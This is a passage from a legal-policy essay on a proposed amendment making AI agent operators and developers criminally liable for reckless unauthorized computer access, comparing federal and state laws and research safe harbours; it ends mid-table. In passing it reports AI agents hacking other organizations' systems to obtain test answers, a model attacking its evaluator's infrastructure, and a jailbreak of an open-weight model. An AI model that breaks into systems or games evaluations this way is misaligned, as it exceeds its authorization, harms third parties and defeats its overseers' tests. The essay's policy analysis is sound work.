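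The intent requirement protects people who never meant to enter a system, or who were mistaken about the facts that made their entry unauthorized. Such cases have been uncommon because people seldom get into someone else's computer without trying, but software agents could make them common. Opponents of the amendments are therefore right that the requirement would matter a great deal to people who use agents, though it did little for the defendants opponents usually cite.

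A recklessness standard would also make the vagueness of "authorization" more dangerous, because the less certain the law is, the more people can be accused of disregarding a risk that they lack authorization. Suppose a sales manager with an account on a wholesaler's customer site tells an agent to log in and collect prices. He has heard that the site's terms ban automated tools and that nobody knows whether such a ban has legal force. Today he can say that he honestly thought his account gave him permission. If recklessness about permission were enough, a prosecutor could reply that he knew he might not have permission and went ahead.

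The manager would still have good defences, since collecting prices is hardly a gross deviation from how law-abiding people behave, but he should not need them. Congress could prevent the problem by limiting the new offence to agents that get past a password or another technical barrier meant to exclude outsiders, much as Aaron's Law would have done for the whole statute. Congress would have to say whether a block on a particular tool counts as such a barrier. The offence would still cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the manager's price list.

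### Who would be newly exposed

The press release carried by Targeted News Service refers to "AI agent operators and developers" without distinguishing large companies from others, and 葉's summary of the bill mentions no minimum size. The amendments would also cover security researchers, whose work raises separate problems.

The employee in case B, who asked an office agent about a late delivery, may count as an operator, along with her firm. She didn't foresee a break-in, so she is safe if the prosecutor has to prove she was reckless. Her position would be weaker if the agent had asked her to approve using the supplier's password. Such prompts protect third parties, but they also create evidence against users. The log will record every approval, even though someone who approves fifty requests a day probably reads very few of them.

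Small firms could also be developers without realising it. A firm that connects a rented model to its email and ordering system has arguably built an agent. The developer clause would then apply, and it requires only that the firm have reason to know the agent can hack. Sellers worried about their own liability would put warnings about unauthorized access into their contracts. An unread warning does not make a firm reckless, because nobody there is aware of the risk, but it may well give the firm reason to know. The developer clause could thus bring back the problem in Drew's case, that criminal liability may depend partly on a document nobody reads.

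The volunteer in case C learns of faults in his framework mainly from strangers' reports. If one report says that an agent deleted a server, the volunteer has been warned, and continuing to publish the code unchanged may be reckless. A company can assign an engineer to the problem, but a volunteer may have a full-time job elsewhere. His safest legal course might be to abandon the project, which would leave existing users without fixes.

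Publishers of open weights have the opposite problem, because they may learn of a weakness and be unable to correct it. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security company, bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and got it to produce dangerous information, including about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Such a publisher can withdraw the model from its own site but cannot recall copies already downloaded. A fair statute would judge the publisher by what it knew when it last made the model available. American prosecutors could also charge an American publisher much more easily than a Chinese one, so the law would burden companies unevenly even if they released similar models.

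### Loss thresholds, size limits and knowledge

A minimum loss would keep trivial incidents out of court, but it would not separate careful people from reckless ones. In case B the supplier's investigation cost $8,000, which exceeds the CFAA's usual $5,000 threshold. Developers would get even less protection, because federal prosecutors may add together losses from related conduct. If 20 users of the volunteer's framework each cause $400 of loss, a prosecutor could argue that the volunteer's total is $8,000, which is over the threshold even though none of the users came close to it. If Congress wants a threshold to protect developers, it should count each incident separately.

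A size limit would protect the small firm and the volunteer more effectively. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That approach suits duties to test models or write safety plans, which are expensive and which only large developers can carry out well. It is a poor fit for the operator offence, because a small firm can rent the same model as a bank. Punishing the bank but excusing a reckless firm of ten people would disregard the harm to the victim and what each operator knew. A size limit would also not help most of the large companies that release open weights.

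Requiring actual awareness of what the particular agent might do would protect more of the people who should not be prosecuted, including the employee in case B, the firm with an unread contract and the volunteer who has had no warning. A laboratory that restarts an agent after an escape could still be prosecuted. The protection would be much weaker if Congress kept "reason to know" for developers.

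### Technology neutrality and the definition of an agent

Security specialists have long criticised the CFAA as too broad. Johnson describes the agent cases as an exception, where the statute is too narrow and leaves a gap. Bailey objects to filling that gap with a special rule, arguing that hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

Dickinson develops a similar objection into a general theory, with the CFAA as his case study. He argues that legislators write rules in reaction to a frightening invention, and that those rules outlast the circumstances they had in mind. In 1986, Congress was worried about sophisticated intruders into government and bank computers. By the early 2000s, office computers were common, and the same words could apply to an employee checking her email. He expects large technology companies to shape new laws to their advantage, and he would rather rely mostly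 on old, general rules such as those of tort and contract.

The case study supports only part of this theory. The CFAA caused trouble because its wording was general and computers became ordinary. A statute limited to "AI agents" could cause the same trouble if most office software comes to contain one. But the case study also shows that general wording can be stretched, and Dickinson's preferred alternative has gaps too, since a victim who has lost only the cost of an investigation often cannot recover it for negligence. Critics who want the amendment to be both technology-neutral and narrow have conflicting aims, because a neutral clause on reckless access would also apply to people who use no agent.

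If Congress does single out agents, it has to define them. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark Warner, summarizes a draft bill about consumers' agents and large online platforms. The bill uses the term "custodial user agent" and lets individuals designate such agents. That makes sense for shopping, but nobody outside OpenAI had designated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Matwyshyn and Pell's proposed replacement for the CFAA defines "epidemic malware" by its primary function, which is to impair several computers and take control of them without consent. A similar test would miss the agent that hacked the Medicare portal, because its job was to research medical spending. Federal law also defines artificial intelligence as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set.

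The table applies these approaches to five kinds of program.

| Definition | Backup script | Web crawler | Morris worm | Office agent | Laboratory's hacking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own steps toward a goal | No | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Existing federal definition of AI | Probably not | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Individual designates it to act for him | No | No | No | Yes | No |
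| Primary function is to harm or control computers | No | No | Yes | No | Arguably |

A definition of autonomous software could also cover crawlers and worms, because they make choices too. A search engine's crawler decides which links to follow, and the Morris worm looked for machines to infect and guessed passwords. Covering the worm would do no harm, since its author intended it to break in. Covering the crawler would matter if violating a website's terms made its visits unauthorized. It would matter much less if the offence required the program to get past a technical barrier, because an ordinary crawler stays on public pages. Congress could then define autonomous software fairly broadly, for example as any program that selects for itself which computers to enter.

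### Fair notice, vagueness and lenity

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a criminal law is void for vagueness if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it lacks minimum guidelines for the officials who enforce it. The court set aside the verdict against Drew on both grounds.

A recklessness standard would not be unconstitutionally vague merely because it requires jurors to judge a risk. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law as vague, but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to a person's actual conduct. The Court has also held that a demanding mental-state requirement can reduce vagueness, because people who are aware of what they are doing have less reason to claim surprise. However, a court still found the charge against Drew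 too vague, because she could knowingly breach MySpace's terms without knowing that doing so was a crime.

The more vulnerable parts of an amendment are the undefined words that recklessness would apply to. A defendant might challenge "authorization" in a case based on terms of service, or "AI agent" in a case about a crawler. A court would be more likely to read such words narrowly than to strike down the whole offence. The lack of guidance for officials is also a practical worry, because the bill would involve every state's attorney general. Dickinson warns that broad discretion lets officials choose a target first and then look for an offence that fits.

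The rule of lenity applies only if the text remains ambiguous after a court has tried the usual methods of interpretation, so it does not narrow a law that is broad but clear. Even when the rule applies, a judge may not reach it until after months of litigation, when a small firm has already paid its lawyers or a volunteer has taken down his code. Clear drafting protects people earlier, when they are deciding whether to run or publish an agent.

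### What the objection leaves standing

Supporters can answer that recklessness excludes most ordinary users, because a prosecutor has to prove awareness of an unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. This is a good defense of the operator clause if that clause requires the operator's own recklessness. It does not defend the developer clause, which a jury could apply to a firm that was unaware of the danger.

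Supporters also point out that victims suffer the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Ohm told the senators that the requirement to prove intent was written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call. These are better arguments for compensation than for punishment, since a careful driver can injure a pedestrian as badly as a drunk one.

The best argument for a recklessness standard is that an intent standard treats the people who know most about the danger like those who know nothing. Under § 1030(a)(2), a manager who has read the test logs and expects five intrusions is as innocent as a clerk who thinks the agent only reads invoices. A recklessness standard could reach the manager without reaching the clerk. Because few people see the logs of thousands of runs, liability would fall mainly on laboratories and large operators. This addresses the worry that the amendments would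 reach millions of users better than any loss threshold would.

Ignorance of the risk may not always protect ordinary users. As people hear about more break-ins and agents explain more of their actions, an office worker may learn that her agent tries any password it finds. Her defence would then depend on whether she had acted reasonably. Congress could protect her by providing that operators are not reckless if they use a commercial agent for its ordinary purpose, leave its safeguards on and have received no specific warning of unauthorized access. This would not protect a laboratory that switches off an agent's refusals in order to test hacking, or an office manager who has seen the agent break in before and lets it carry on.

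## Effects on security research and AI safety testing

A rule that protects people who use a commercial agent for its ordinary purpose, with its safeguards on, would not protect security researchers. They look for unusual behaviour, often with the safeguards off, and they know better than most people what their tools can do. They now rely mainly on the CFAA's intent requirement and the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting them, and a recklessness standard would make them depend much more on the policy.

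### What protects researchers now

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed its prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. A researcher qualifies if he accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, does so in a way "designed to avoid any harm" to people, and uses what he learns mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who finds flaws to extort the owners does not qualify. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), the evidence must show both that the conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be.

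Prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General, and sometimes need approval, before bringing a case against the advice of the Justice Department's computer crime section, Legal News (2022) reported. Leonard Bailey, who doubts that the CFAA covers the 2026 break-ins, helped develop the department's approach to research, according to Johnson.

The department does not appear to have changed the policy since. In August 2026, Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for people who report security flaws, still treated it as the federal backstop in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. But the policy is only guidance, so the department could withdraw it without asking Congress, just as it replaced its 2014 policy with this one.

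The policy also binds only federal prosecutors. EFF's *DOJ’s New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) criticizes the policy for doing nothing about civil suits or state hacking laws, some of which are broader than the CFAA. The security company Rapid7 (2021) estimated that researchers face threats of private lawsuits over "loss" much more often than federal prosecution. The Hawley–Murphy bill would add another ground for such lawsuits.

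The policy would probably apply to a new offence in the CFAA, but it would help researchers less than they might expect. Someone who consciously disregards an unjustifiable risk has not designed their work to avoid harm, as the policy requires. Prosecutors would therefore conclude that the policy did not apply if they had good evidence of recklessness, and without that evidence they would have no case anyway.

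### Expertise as evidence of awareness

Unlike an office clerk, a penetration tester cannot plausibly claim that it never occurred to him that an autonomous agent might hack someone, because clients hire him for knowing such things. His training, conference talks and earlier reports would help a prosecutor prove that he was aware of the danger. He would then have to contest the other elements of recklessness by arguing that the risk was small, that the work justified it or that his precautions were sensible. His legal exposure would depend on his tools and the wording of the amendment.

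Automated scanners send test messages to many computers to find which ones run vulnerable software. People who scan the internet know that old devices occasionally crash when they receive an unexpected message. A scanner that follows a fixed script is not an AI agent, so the Hawley–Murphy bill should not affect it. An amendment that covered any reckless transmission would affect it, and researchers who use such scanners would have to show that the value of the scan justified the crashes.

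Another bill now before Congress, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915), may affect scanning more directly. It would prohibit anyone from sending a disguised bot to a website in a manner "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" the site's operation. This wording is stricter than a recklessness standard because it does not require the person to know of the risk. Brown (2026) observes in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that cybersecurity researchers, journalists and lawyers all use automated tools, sometimes with good reason to stay anonymous.

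Exploits are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Researchers publish them to prove that a flaw is real, knowing that criminals may copy them. A researcher who publishes an ordinary exploit does not run anyone's agent, so the operator offence would not cover him. If Congress revived the 1994 reckless-release offence, he could argue that the criminal's decision to attack broke the chain of causation, but that argument might fail.

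Developers of penetration-testing agents have a harder problem, because their agents hack by design and a prosecutor could use the sales material to prove what they knew. The case would then depend entirely on whether the developer had reasonable safeguards, and nobody has settled what those are for a product meant to break into computers. A technical block on access to systems outside the agreed scope of the test is the obvious candidate.

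Specialists who study live malware run captured programs on isolated machines, sometimes with a limited internet connection to see which servers the programs contact. They know that a program will attack other computers if it can. Most malware is not an AI agent, so this work, too, would face liability mainly under an amendment that covered all software. The value of the research would justify a connection that the specialists need and monitor, but not one that they forgot to close.

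### A penetration tester's agent leaves its scope

In case D, a tester's agent breaks into a system that is not on its written list of targets. Today the tester can argue that he never meant to enter that system, but under a recklessness standard the list would help the prosecutor.

The tester might answer that the agent had always kept to its list. Suppose it had completed 200 earlier jobs without straying. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/200)). At that rate, a firm that ran 300 jobs a year should expect four or five intrusions annually. A clean record therefore supports the tester's claim that he thought the agent was safe, but it does not show that the risk was negligible.

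The tester's precautions would matter more than the record. If he used a network filter to block every address outside the list, and the agent got around it through a connection the client had never mentioned, a jury should acquit him. If he only told the agent to stay in scope, having seen agents ignore such instructions, the jury might well convict him, because a filter is easy to set up and would not have interfered with the test.

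If the unlisted system belongs to the client, a contract that covered all the client's systems would have avoided the problem. A tester could also require human approval before the agent attacks any new address. That would slow the work and make the test less like a real attack, but these drawbacks are acceptable when the alternative is an unsupervised agent breaking into a stranger's network. Testers who still fear prosecution may stop using agents altogether while criminals go on using them.

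### The proposals of 2015 and 2016

Researchers have opposed a similar expansion of the CFAA before. Section 1030(a)(6) punishes people who traffic in passwords "knowingly and with intent to defraud". In January 2015 the Obama administration proposed to replace intent to defraud with willfulness and to extend the offence to "any other means of access". The trafficker would have had to know, or have reason to know, that someone would use what he supplied to enter or damage a computer illegally.

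Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, took up the idea later that year in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. EFF warned in *Senator Sheldon Whitehouse Wants to Make the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2015) about the amendment's effect on penetration-testing software that researchers and consultants use. It also asked whether prosecutors would call an exploit described at a conference a "means of access" and argue that the researcher who described it knew his testing was wrongful.

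The amendment never received a vote. Whitehouse and two colleagues tried again in 2016 with the Botnet Prevention Act (a botnet is a network of hijacked computers). In *Heads Up Internet* (2016), EFF promised to oppose that proposal "in whatever form it takes". Congress did not pass it.

By 2018, the wording in the International Cybercrime Prevention Act bill was much narrower. It covered people who sold access to illegally damaged computers, which few researchers do, if the buyer intended further crime and the seller knew or had reason to know about both the damage and the intent.

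The 2015 proposal and the Hawley–Murphy developer offence both use the phrase "reason to know". The worry about conference talks applies less to the 2026 bill, since giving a talk is neither running nor building an agent, but the bill could still affect researchers who publish a working hacking agent.

No major security or digital-rights group appears to have taken a public position on the 2026 bill itself. In its general comments, EFF is more open to new liability than its history would suggest. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, published before Hawley announced the bill, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) wrote that new legislation should close gaps in existing law so that AI companies do not take "unreasonable risks" with the public's security. They thought stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face break-in.

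In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) likewise blamed the companies for skipping basic precautions and for failing to detect most of the incidents until long afterwards. This criticism supports holding careless laboratories liable, but it is not an endorsement of prison sentences or a wider CFAA. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC has opposed a different Senate proposal, which would reduce technology firms' liability.

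### How legal risk affects research already

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarises interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, and with lawyers and other professionals who have together helped thousands more. Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had found security flaws and kept them secret for fear of legal trouble ("stockpiling"). One of them was tempted when a stranger offered a large sum for their undisclosed flaws and their silence, but did not sell.

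The study is qualitative, so it shows that these things happen but not how often. A 2016 survey organised through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, gives a rough idea, with about 60 percent of some 400 researchers saying that the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. But the respondents chose to take part and were describing what they might do.

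New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* reports that the think tank's Open Technology Institute limited which products it tested and which findings it published because of possible penalties under the CFAA and copyright law. When a bill proposed higher CFAA penalties in 2025, Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that broad and ambiguous hacking laws discourage good-faith researchers.

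Security researchers also face legal risks outside the CFAA. Those whom Pisaniello and colleagues interviewed mentioned contract law most often, because their work may breach the terms of service of the products they study, and the CFAA second most often. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's weekly briefing, a federal judge in July 2026 ordered the deletion of published research on breaking into iPhones. The order was made on trade-secret grounds, so a CFAA defence would not have prevented it.

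The interviews also suggest that the Hawley–Murphy bill's civil provisions would worry researchers at least as much as its criminal ones. A company can threaten to sue without persuading a prosecutor, and even a weak threat is expensive to answer. One lawyer said that vendors often drop a threat as soon as a lawyer appears for the researcher, which does not help researchers who cannot afford one.

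### When the subject of the test is an AI model

The break-ins at other companies by OpenAI and Anthropic models happened while the two companies were measuring how well their models could hack. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in July that a model had tried to break into the institute's own test infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible task, according to *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). Anyone who seriously tests a model's hacking ability has to expect such attempts.

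The 2022 policy fits these accidents badly because it protects people who enter a computer to find flaws in that computer or others like it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems to steal test answers, and OpenAI was studying its own model rather than trying to make Hugging Face safer. A laboratory is protected today because it did not intend the entry, and a recklessness standard would remove that protection.

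Outside researchers have a different problem, because they need permission from the companies whose models they test. In *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms*, McLaughlin (2024) reported calls for the department to extend its protection to these researchers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has asked Congress for a safe harbour for research on generative AI platforms. In January 2026, CyberScoop reported that HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding flaws, was offering companies a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it can promise not to take legal action against people who test its model, but it cannot waive the claims of a third party whose system the test breaks into.

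The developer offence might also make models less useful to researchers, because a company liable for weak safeguards has a reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. When Hugging Face investigated its own break-in, commercial models refused to help with the forensic work, so its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledged in a 2025 draft that developers may be unable to tell research from misuse without more context. Its suggestions include early access for verified organisations, which does not help researchers who work alone.

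*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* makes this argument about state laws on advanced AI, but presents the effect as an inference, since no law requires developers to refuse such requests. California's law, for example, concerns disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hawley–Murphy developer offence would apply to ordinary computer break-ins, so it would give developers a stronger reason to refuse.

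### Reasons not to look

A test that reveals dangerous behavior also proves that the developer knew about it. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a company's new agent has a flaw that makes it break into other people's systems. A test that would find the flaw costs $30,000, and a repair costs $200,000. An unrepaired flaw has a one in four chance of causing an incident that costs the victims $2 million.

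If the company is liable only when it is reckless, it pays nothing for an incident it never foresaw. Skipping the test is therefore free, while testing costs an average of $70,000 (30,000 + 0.2 × 200,000). If the company had to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, skipping the test would cost an average of $100,000 (0.2 × 0.25 × 2,000,000), so testing would be cheaper.

Large laboratories have commercial reasons to test, and their customers expect it. A recklessness standard is more likely to discourage smaller steps, such as following up an odd alert or searching old records, as Anthropic did when it found its three incidents. A nervous lawyer might have advised against that search, because anything it found would make later runs harder to defend.

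By contrast, Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, along with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. A record that shows a sensible decision can help the defence, but a memo that describes the danger and then approves the test without dealing with it would be strong evidence for the prosecution.

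The doctrine of willful blindness only partly solves the problem, because it applies to firms that avoid confirming a suspicion, and a firm that has never looked for risks may not suspect any. A "reason to know" standard goes somewhat further, but it requires the firm to have information that points to the risk, which such a firm may also lack.

A legal duty to test would work better. Congress could require developers to test agents for unauthorized access before release and penalise those that do not, so that developers could no longer avoid penalties by remaining ignorant of the risks. Strict civil liability would have much the same effect without requiring anyone to specify the tests, as the $100,000 figure shows. Porcaro argues that American tort rules on ultrahazardous activities already provide a framework for such liability. However, neither approach would make a company report an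 incident that its victim has not noticed.

Aviation offers a model for that. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Congress could similarly bar prosecutors from using a prompt report to prove recklessness about the incident it describes. They should still be able to use the report in a case about later runs, because otherwise a laboratory could report its first escape, change nothing and still be protected.

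If the deadline were seven days from the discovery of an incident, Anthropic would have met it for the two organizations it reached, since it notified them within days of finding the break-ins. OpenAI would have missed it in the Medicare case, because its security team had documented the breach at least 29 days before the company reported it.

### Defences that Congress could write

Rapid7 proposed a CFAA defence for researchers who take steps such as minimising damage and trying to tell the owner about the flaw. The defence would block private suits based on loss alone but allow those involving physical injury or threats to public health or safety. The proposal distinguishes legitimate researchers from attackers and "reckless actors". That distinction makes sense when the offence requires intentional access, but if the offence were recklessness, a tester would have to disprove the charge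 to use the defence.

A list of concrete precautions would be more useful because testers could check before a job whether their plans met it. Congress could provide that testers are not reckless if they have written permission for the job, block the agent from network addresses outside the job's scope, have someone monitor the agent, and stop the test and report the problem as soon as the agent goes outside that scope.

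Latvia is considering a rule based on researchers' conduct rather than their motives. Its July 2026 draft would let them probe essential services and access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery", according to a later issue of *Policy Pulse*. Researchers could follow that rule more easily than they could prove good motives. The rule would be hard on a tester whose unsupervised agent copied a whole database, but such testers most need an incentive to supervise their agents.

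American copyright law has a research exemption with more legal force than the charging policy, because courts have to apply it, including in private suits. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The exemption lets researchers do so in good faith on a device they have lawfully acquired, or with the permission of the computer's owner. But it lasts only three years at a time, and comments on the latest requests to renew it were due on 28 September, *Policy Pulse* reported. By its own terms, it is also no defence under other laws, including the CFAA.

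Copying the DMCA's security-research exemption into the CFAA would not solve the problem. A researcher who owns a phone has a good claim to examine it, but an agent that strays enters someone else's computer. The Copyright Office also refused in 2024 to create a similar exemption for research on generative AI, reasoning that platforms' own restrictions were the main obstacle to that research.

The owner's consent is a simpler protection, and Connecticut's new law on advanced AI offers a model. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", which excludes tests done with permission. Disclose.io also suggests a sentence stating that a statute does not require developers to refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems that the user is allowed to test. Congress could add that sentence to the developer offence with little harm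 to victims.

A laboratory that loses control of an agent cannot rely on consent, because the victim never gave it. Congress could cover such cases by creating a safe harbour for contained testing. To qualify, a laboratory would have to arrange an independent check that the test network was closed, keep someone on duty with the power to stop the run, and find the cause of any earlier escape before restarting. The laboratory in case A would not qualify, because nobody had checked the connection. Before resuming testing on 7 July, OpenAI would have had to show that it understood how its agents had taken over an internal service.

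The table shows how far each protection would help the tester in case D if the unlisted system belonged to a stranger.

| Protection | Status | Who must respect it | Help for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 charging policy | In force | Federal prosecutors | Some, if he designed the test to avoid harm |
| Copyright exemption | In force, temporary | Courts, in cases about digital locks | None against a hacking claim |
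| HackerOne's safe harbour | Voluntary | Companies that adopt it | None, unless the stranger has adopted it and it covers the system |
| Rapid7's defence | Proposed | Courts | Some, if he limited the damage and told the owner |
| List of precautions | Hypothetical | Courts | Full, if he took them all |
| Owner's consent | Available now | Courts and the owner | None, because the stranger did not consent |
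| Contained testing | Hypothetical | Courts | None, because he was testing live systems |

A safe harbour from prosecution need not also exempt a tester or laboratory from paying to repair other people's systems that a test damages. Companies can insure against that cost and include it in the price of a test, whereas the owners of those systems had no say in whether the test took place.

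## How state computer-crime laws compare

A federal safe harbour would not protect testers from state prosecutors. Every state has its own computer-crime law, and at least four (Delaware, Connecticut, Arizona and New Hampshire) already punish people who recklessly disrupt a computer service, even if they never meant to enter the computer. California, New York and Texas generally require knowledge. If an agent strays across state lines, its operator could therefore be guilty of a felony in one state but of no crime in another.

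### States that punish reckless disruption

Section 934 of the Delaware Code applies to anyone who, without authorization, "intentionally or recklessly disrupts or degrades" computer services or causes that to happen. The Connecticut General Assembly adopted nearly the same wording in 1984, in § 53a-251(d). Its *Penal Code* (2026), a supplement containing the sections changed in 2025, does not include that section. The equivalent clause in the New Hampshire General Court's *Computer Related Offenses* uses "knowingly" instead of "intentionally". Arizona's clause, in the Arizona Legislature's *Computer tampering; venue; forfeiture; classification*, covers "recklessly disrupting" services and doesn't mention intent. All four states define recklessness much as the Model Penal Code does, so the defendant must have been aware of the risk.

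These offences require the disruption to be unauthorized, not the entry. If a company knowingly runs a dangerous agent that crashes a hospital's server, the company escapes the CFAA's reckless-damage offence because it never intended the entry. In Delaware, a prosecutor would need to prove only that the company consciously disregarded the risk of an unauthorized disruption. The word "causes" also helps the prosecutor, because the company caused the crash by running the agent, regardless of who entered the server.

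Reckless entry is not a crime in Delaware, Connecticut, New Hampshire or Arizona. The first three punish unauthorized access only if the person knew that he had no authorization, and Arizona requires the access to be knowing. Connecticut and New Hampshire also provide a defence for a person who "reasonably could not have known" that his access was unauthorized. This defence does not extend the crime to people who should have known, because the statutes plainly require knowledge. A prosecutor could argue that the defence would then be pointless, since anyone who didn't know would already be innocent, but the drafters probably added it out of caution.

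An agent that only copies files disrupts nothing, but Delaware, Connecticut and New Hampshire also punish anyone who recklessly and without authorization "takes data", which might include copying it. A defence lawyer would point out that each state covers copying in a separate clause, which requires intent, or knowledge in New Hampshire. If copying counted as taking, prosecutors would hardly ever need that clause. A prosecutor would answer that most people call copying a customer database theft. The defence has the better argument, but liability in most of the 2026 incidents would depend on whether courts accept it.

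The same three states punish recklessly adding to the data on a computer system. Read literally, that is extremely broad, because almost any visit to a computer adds a line to its log. An operator who suspected that his agent might visit systems where it wasn't welcome could be guilty even if the agent did nothing else there. A court would probably avoid convicting someone over a log entry, but Congress should not copy the phrase.

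### How the penalties differ

Connecticut grades its offences by the damage or by the value of the property affected. Reinhart's *Penalties for Computer Hacking* (2012), a report for the state's legislators, lists maximum prison terms ranging from six months for damage of $500 or less to 20 years for damage over $10,000. Delaware's top grade also starts at $10,000 but carries a maximum of eight years. According to the New Hampshire General Court's *Computer Crime Penalties*, causing more than $1,500 in damage is a class A felony in that state, with a maximum term of 15 years.

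The maximum sentence can depend more on how a state values data than on the harm done. Connecticut values private personal data at $1,500, and Delaware values it at $500. Neither state's law makes clear whether that value applies to each person's data or to everything taken. Under the per-person reading, if an agent recklessly took seven people's records, they would be worth $10,500 in Connecticut, enough for the 20-year maximum. In Delaware the same records would be worth $3,500, and the maximum would be two years.

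These rules can also produce a much lower figure than the CFAA's definition of loss. In case B, federal law counts the $8,000 the supplier spent on its investigation as loss. Connecticut and Delaware instead measure the damage to the property or its market value, and set the amount at $250 if that cannot be determined.

In Arizona, reckless disruption is a class 4 felony however small the damage, with a maximum sentence of three years and nine months for a first offence. It is a class 2 felony if the target is critical infrastructure. Knowingly entering a computer without authority is only a class 6 felony, so an operator who recklessly lets an agent slow down a web server for ten minutes faces a longer maximum sentence than an intruder who deliberately reads everything on it. The court must also order the forfeiture of any computer system the defendant used in the crime, if he owned it or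 was its only user. A laboratory could therefore lose the cluster of machines on which its agents ran.

Three of the four states treat danger to people as an aggravating factor even if nobody is hurt. In Connecticut and New Hampshire, a computer crime becomes a felony if the offender recklessly creates a risk of serious physical injury. Delaware has a similar rule but does not specify a mental element for the risk. These rules are close to the endangerment offence that Congress could write for agents, except that they require an underlying computer crime.

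### Illinois and "reason to know"

Illinois's hacking law already uses the phrase "reason to know", as the Hawley–Murphy developer clause does, but for a much narrower purpose. *Computer tampering* makes it a crime to insert a program into someone's computer "knowing or having reason to know" that it contains commands that "will or may" damage the computer, delete data or cause loss to users.

The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant knowingly inserted the program without the owner's authorization. Having reason to know is enough only for the program's harmful content. A man who puts a free utility on his neighbour's computer without asking, and ignores several reviews warning that it wipes disks, is therefore guilty. A company that sells the utility to willing customers is not guilty, because they authorized its installation.

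In Illinois, by contrast, the offence is complete when someone inserts the program or tries to, even if no harm results. A first conviction is a class 4 felony, normally punishable by one to three years in prison. A victim who suffers loss can sue, and the court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, which could deter weak claims against researchers as well as help victims. The more serious offence in the Illinois General Assembly's *Aggravated computer tampering* applies only to a defendant who knowingly disrupted vital public services or knowingly created a strong probability of death or great bodily harm, so "reason to know" is not enough for the highest penalties.

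Delaware goes further in § 938, which makes it a crime to "intentionally, recklessly or negligently" fail to stop sending commercial email after the recipient asks. A business could in principle be guilty if its agent kept emailing a customer because nobody had connected it to the opt-out list. This is a weak precedent for negligence in computer-crime law, because the sender has received a specific request to stop. Federal law on commercial email has probably also displaced most of the provision.

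### States that require knowledge or intent

California's Penal Code § 502 punishes a person who knowingly accesses a computer and without permission copies, alters or destroys data. It separately punishes knowingly disrupting computer services. Knowledge is the basic requirement throughout, and the statute has no equivalent of Delaware's "recklessly". Owners of computers and data can sue for damage or loss.

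FindLaw lists five kinds of offence in New York's article 156: unauthorized use, computer trespass, computer tampering, unlawful duplication and criminal possession of computer-related material. The basic offence is knowingly using or accessing a computer without authorization. Tampering also requires intentionally altering or destroying data.

Texas § 33.02 applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without the owner's effective consent. This resembles the federal access element, but in Texas consent is not effective if someone uses it for a purpose other than the one for which the owner gave it, so the police sergeant in *Van Buren* might have been guilty under Texas law. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the federal statute does not bind a state court interpreting a state law.

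Missouri's § 569.095 fits this group less well. It requires a person to act knowingly and either without authorization or "without reasonable grounds to believe" that he has it. The second phrase resembles a negligence standard for permission, because an honest but unreasonable belief that he had authorization may not protect him from liability.

Connecticut has a second hacking law that combines intent with recklessness. Section 53-451, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Computer Crimes*, covers anyone who uses a computer without authority and with the intent to do something such as copy or erase data. The offence is a minor misdemeanor, but if it causes more than $2,500 of damage, it becomes a more serious misdemeanor when the person acted with "reckless disregard for the consequences" and a felony when he acted with malice. Recklessness here only increases the penalty for someone who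 already meant to do wrong. Oddly, a person who recklessly causes $11,000 of damage faces about one year under § 53-451 but up to 20 years under Connecticut's other hacking law, which doesn't require proof of this additional intent.

### The laws side by side

The table gives one main offence for each state and the maximum prison term for a first conviction. "Access" means entering a computer without permission.

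| Law | Conduct | Mental element | Access required | Maximum term | Civil claim | Research exception |
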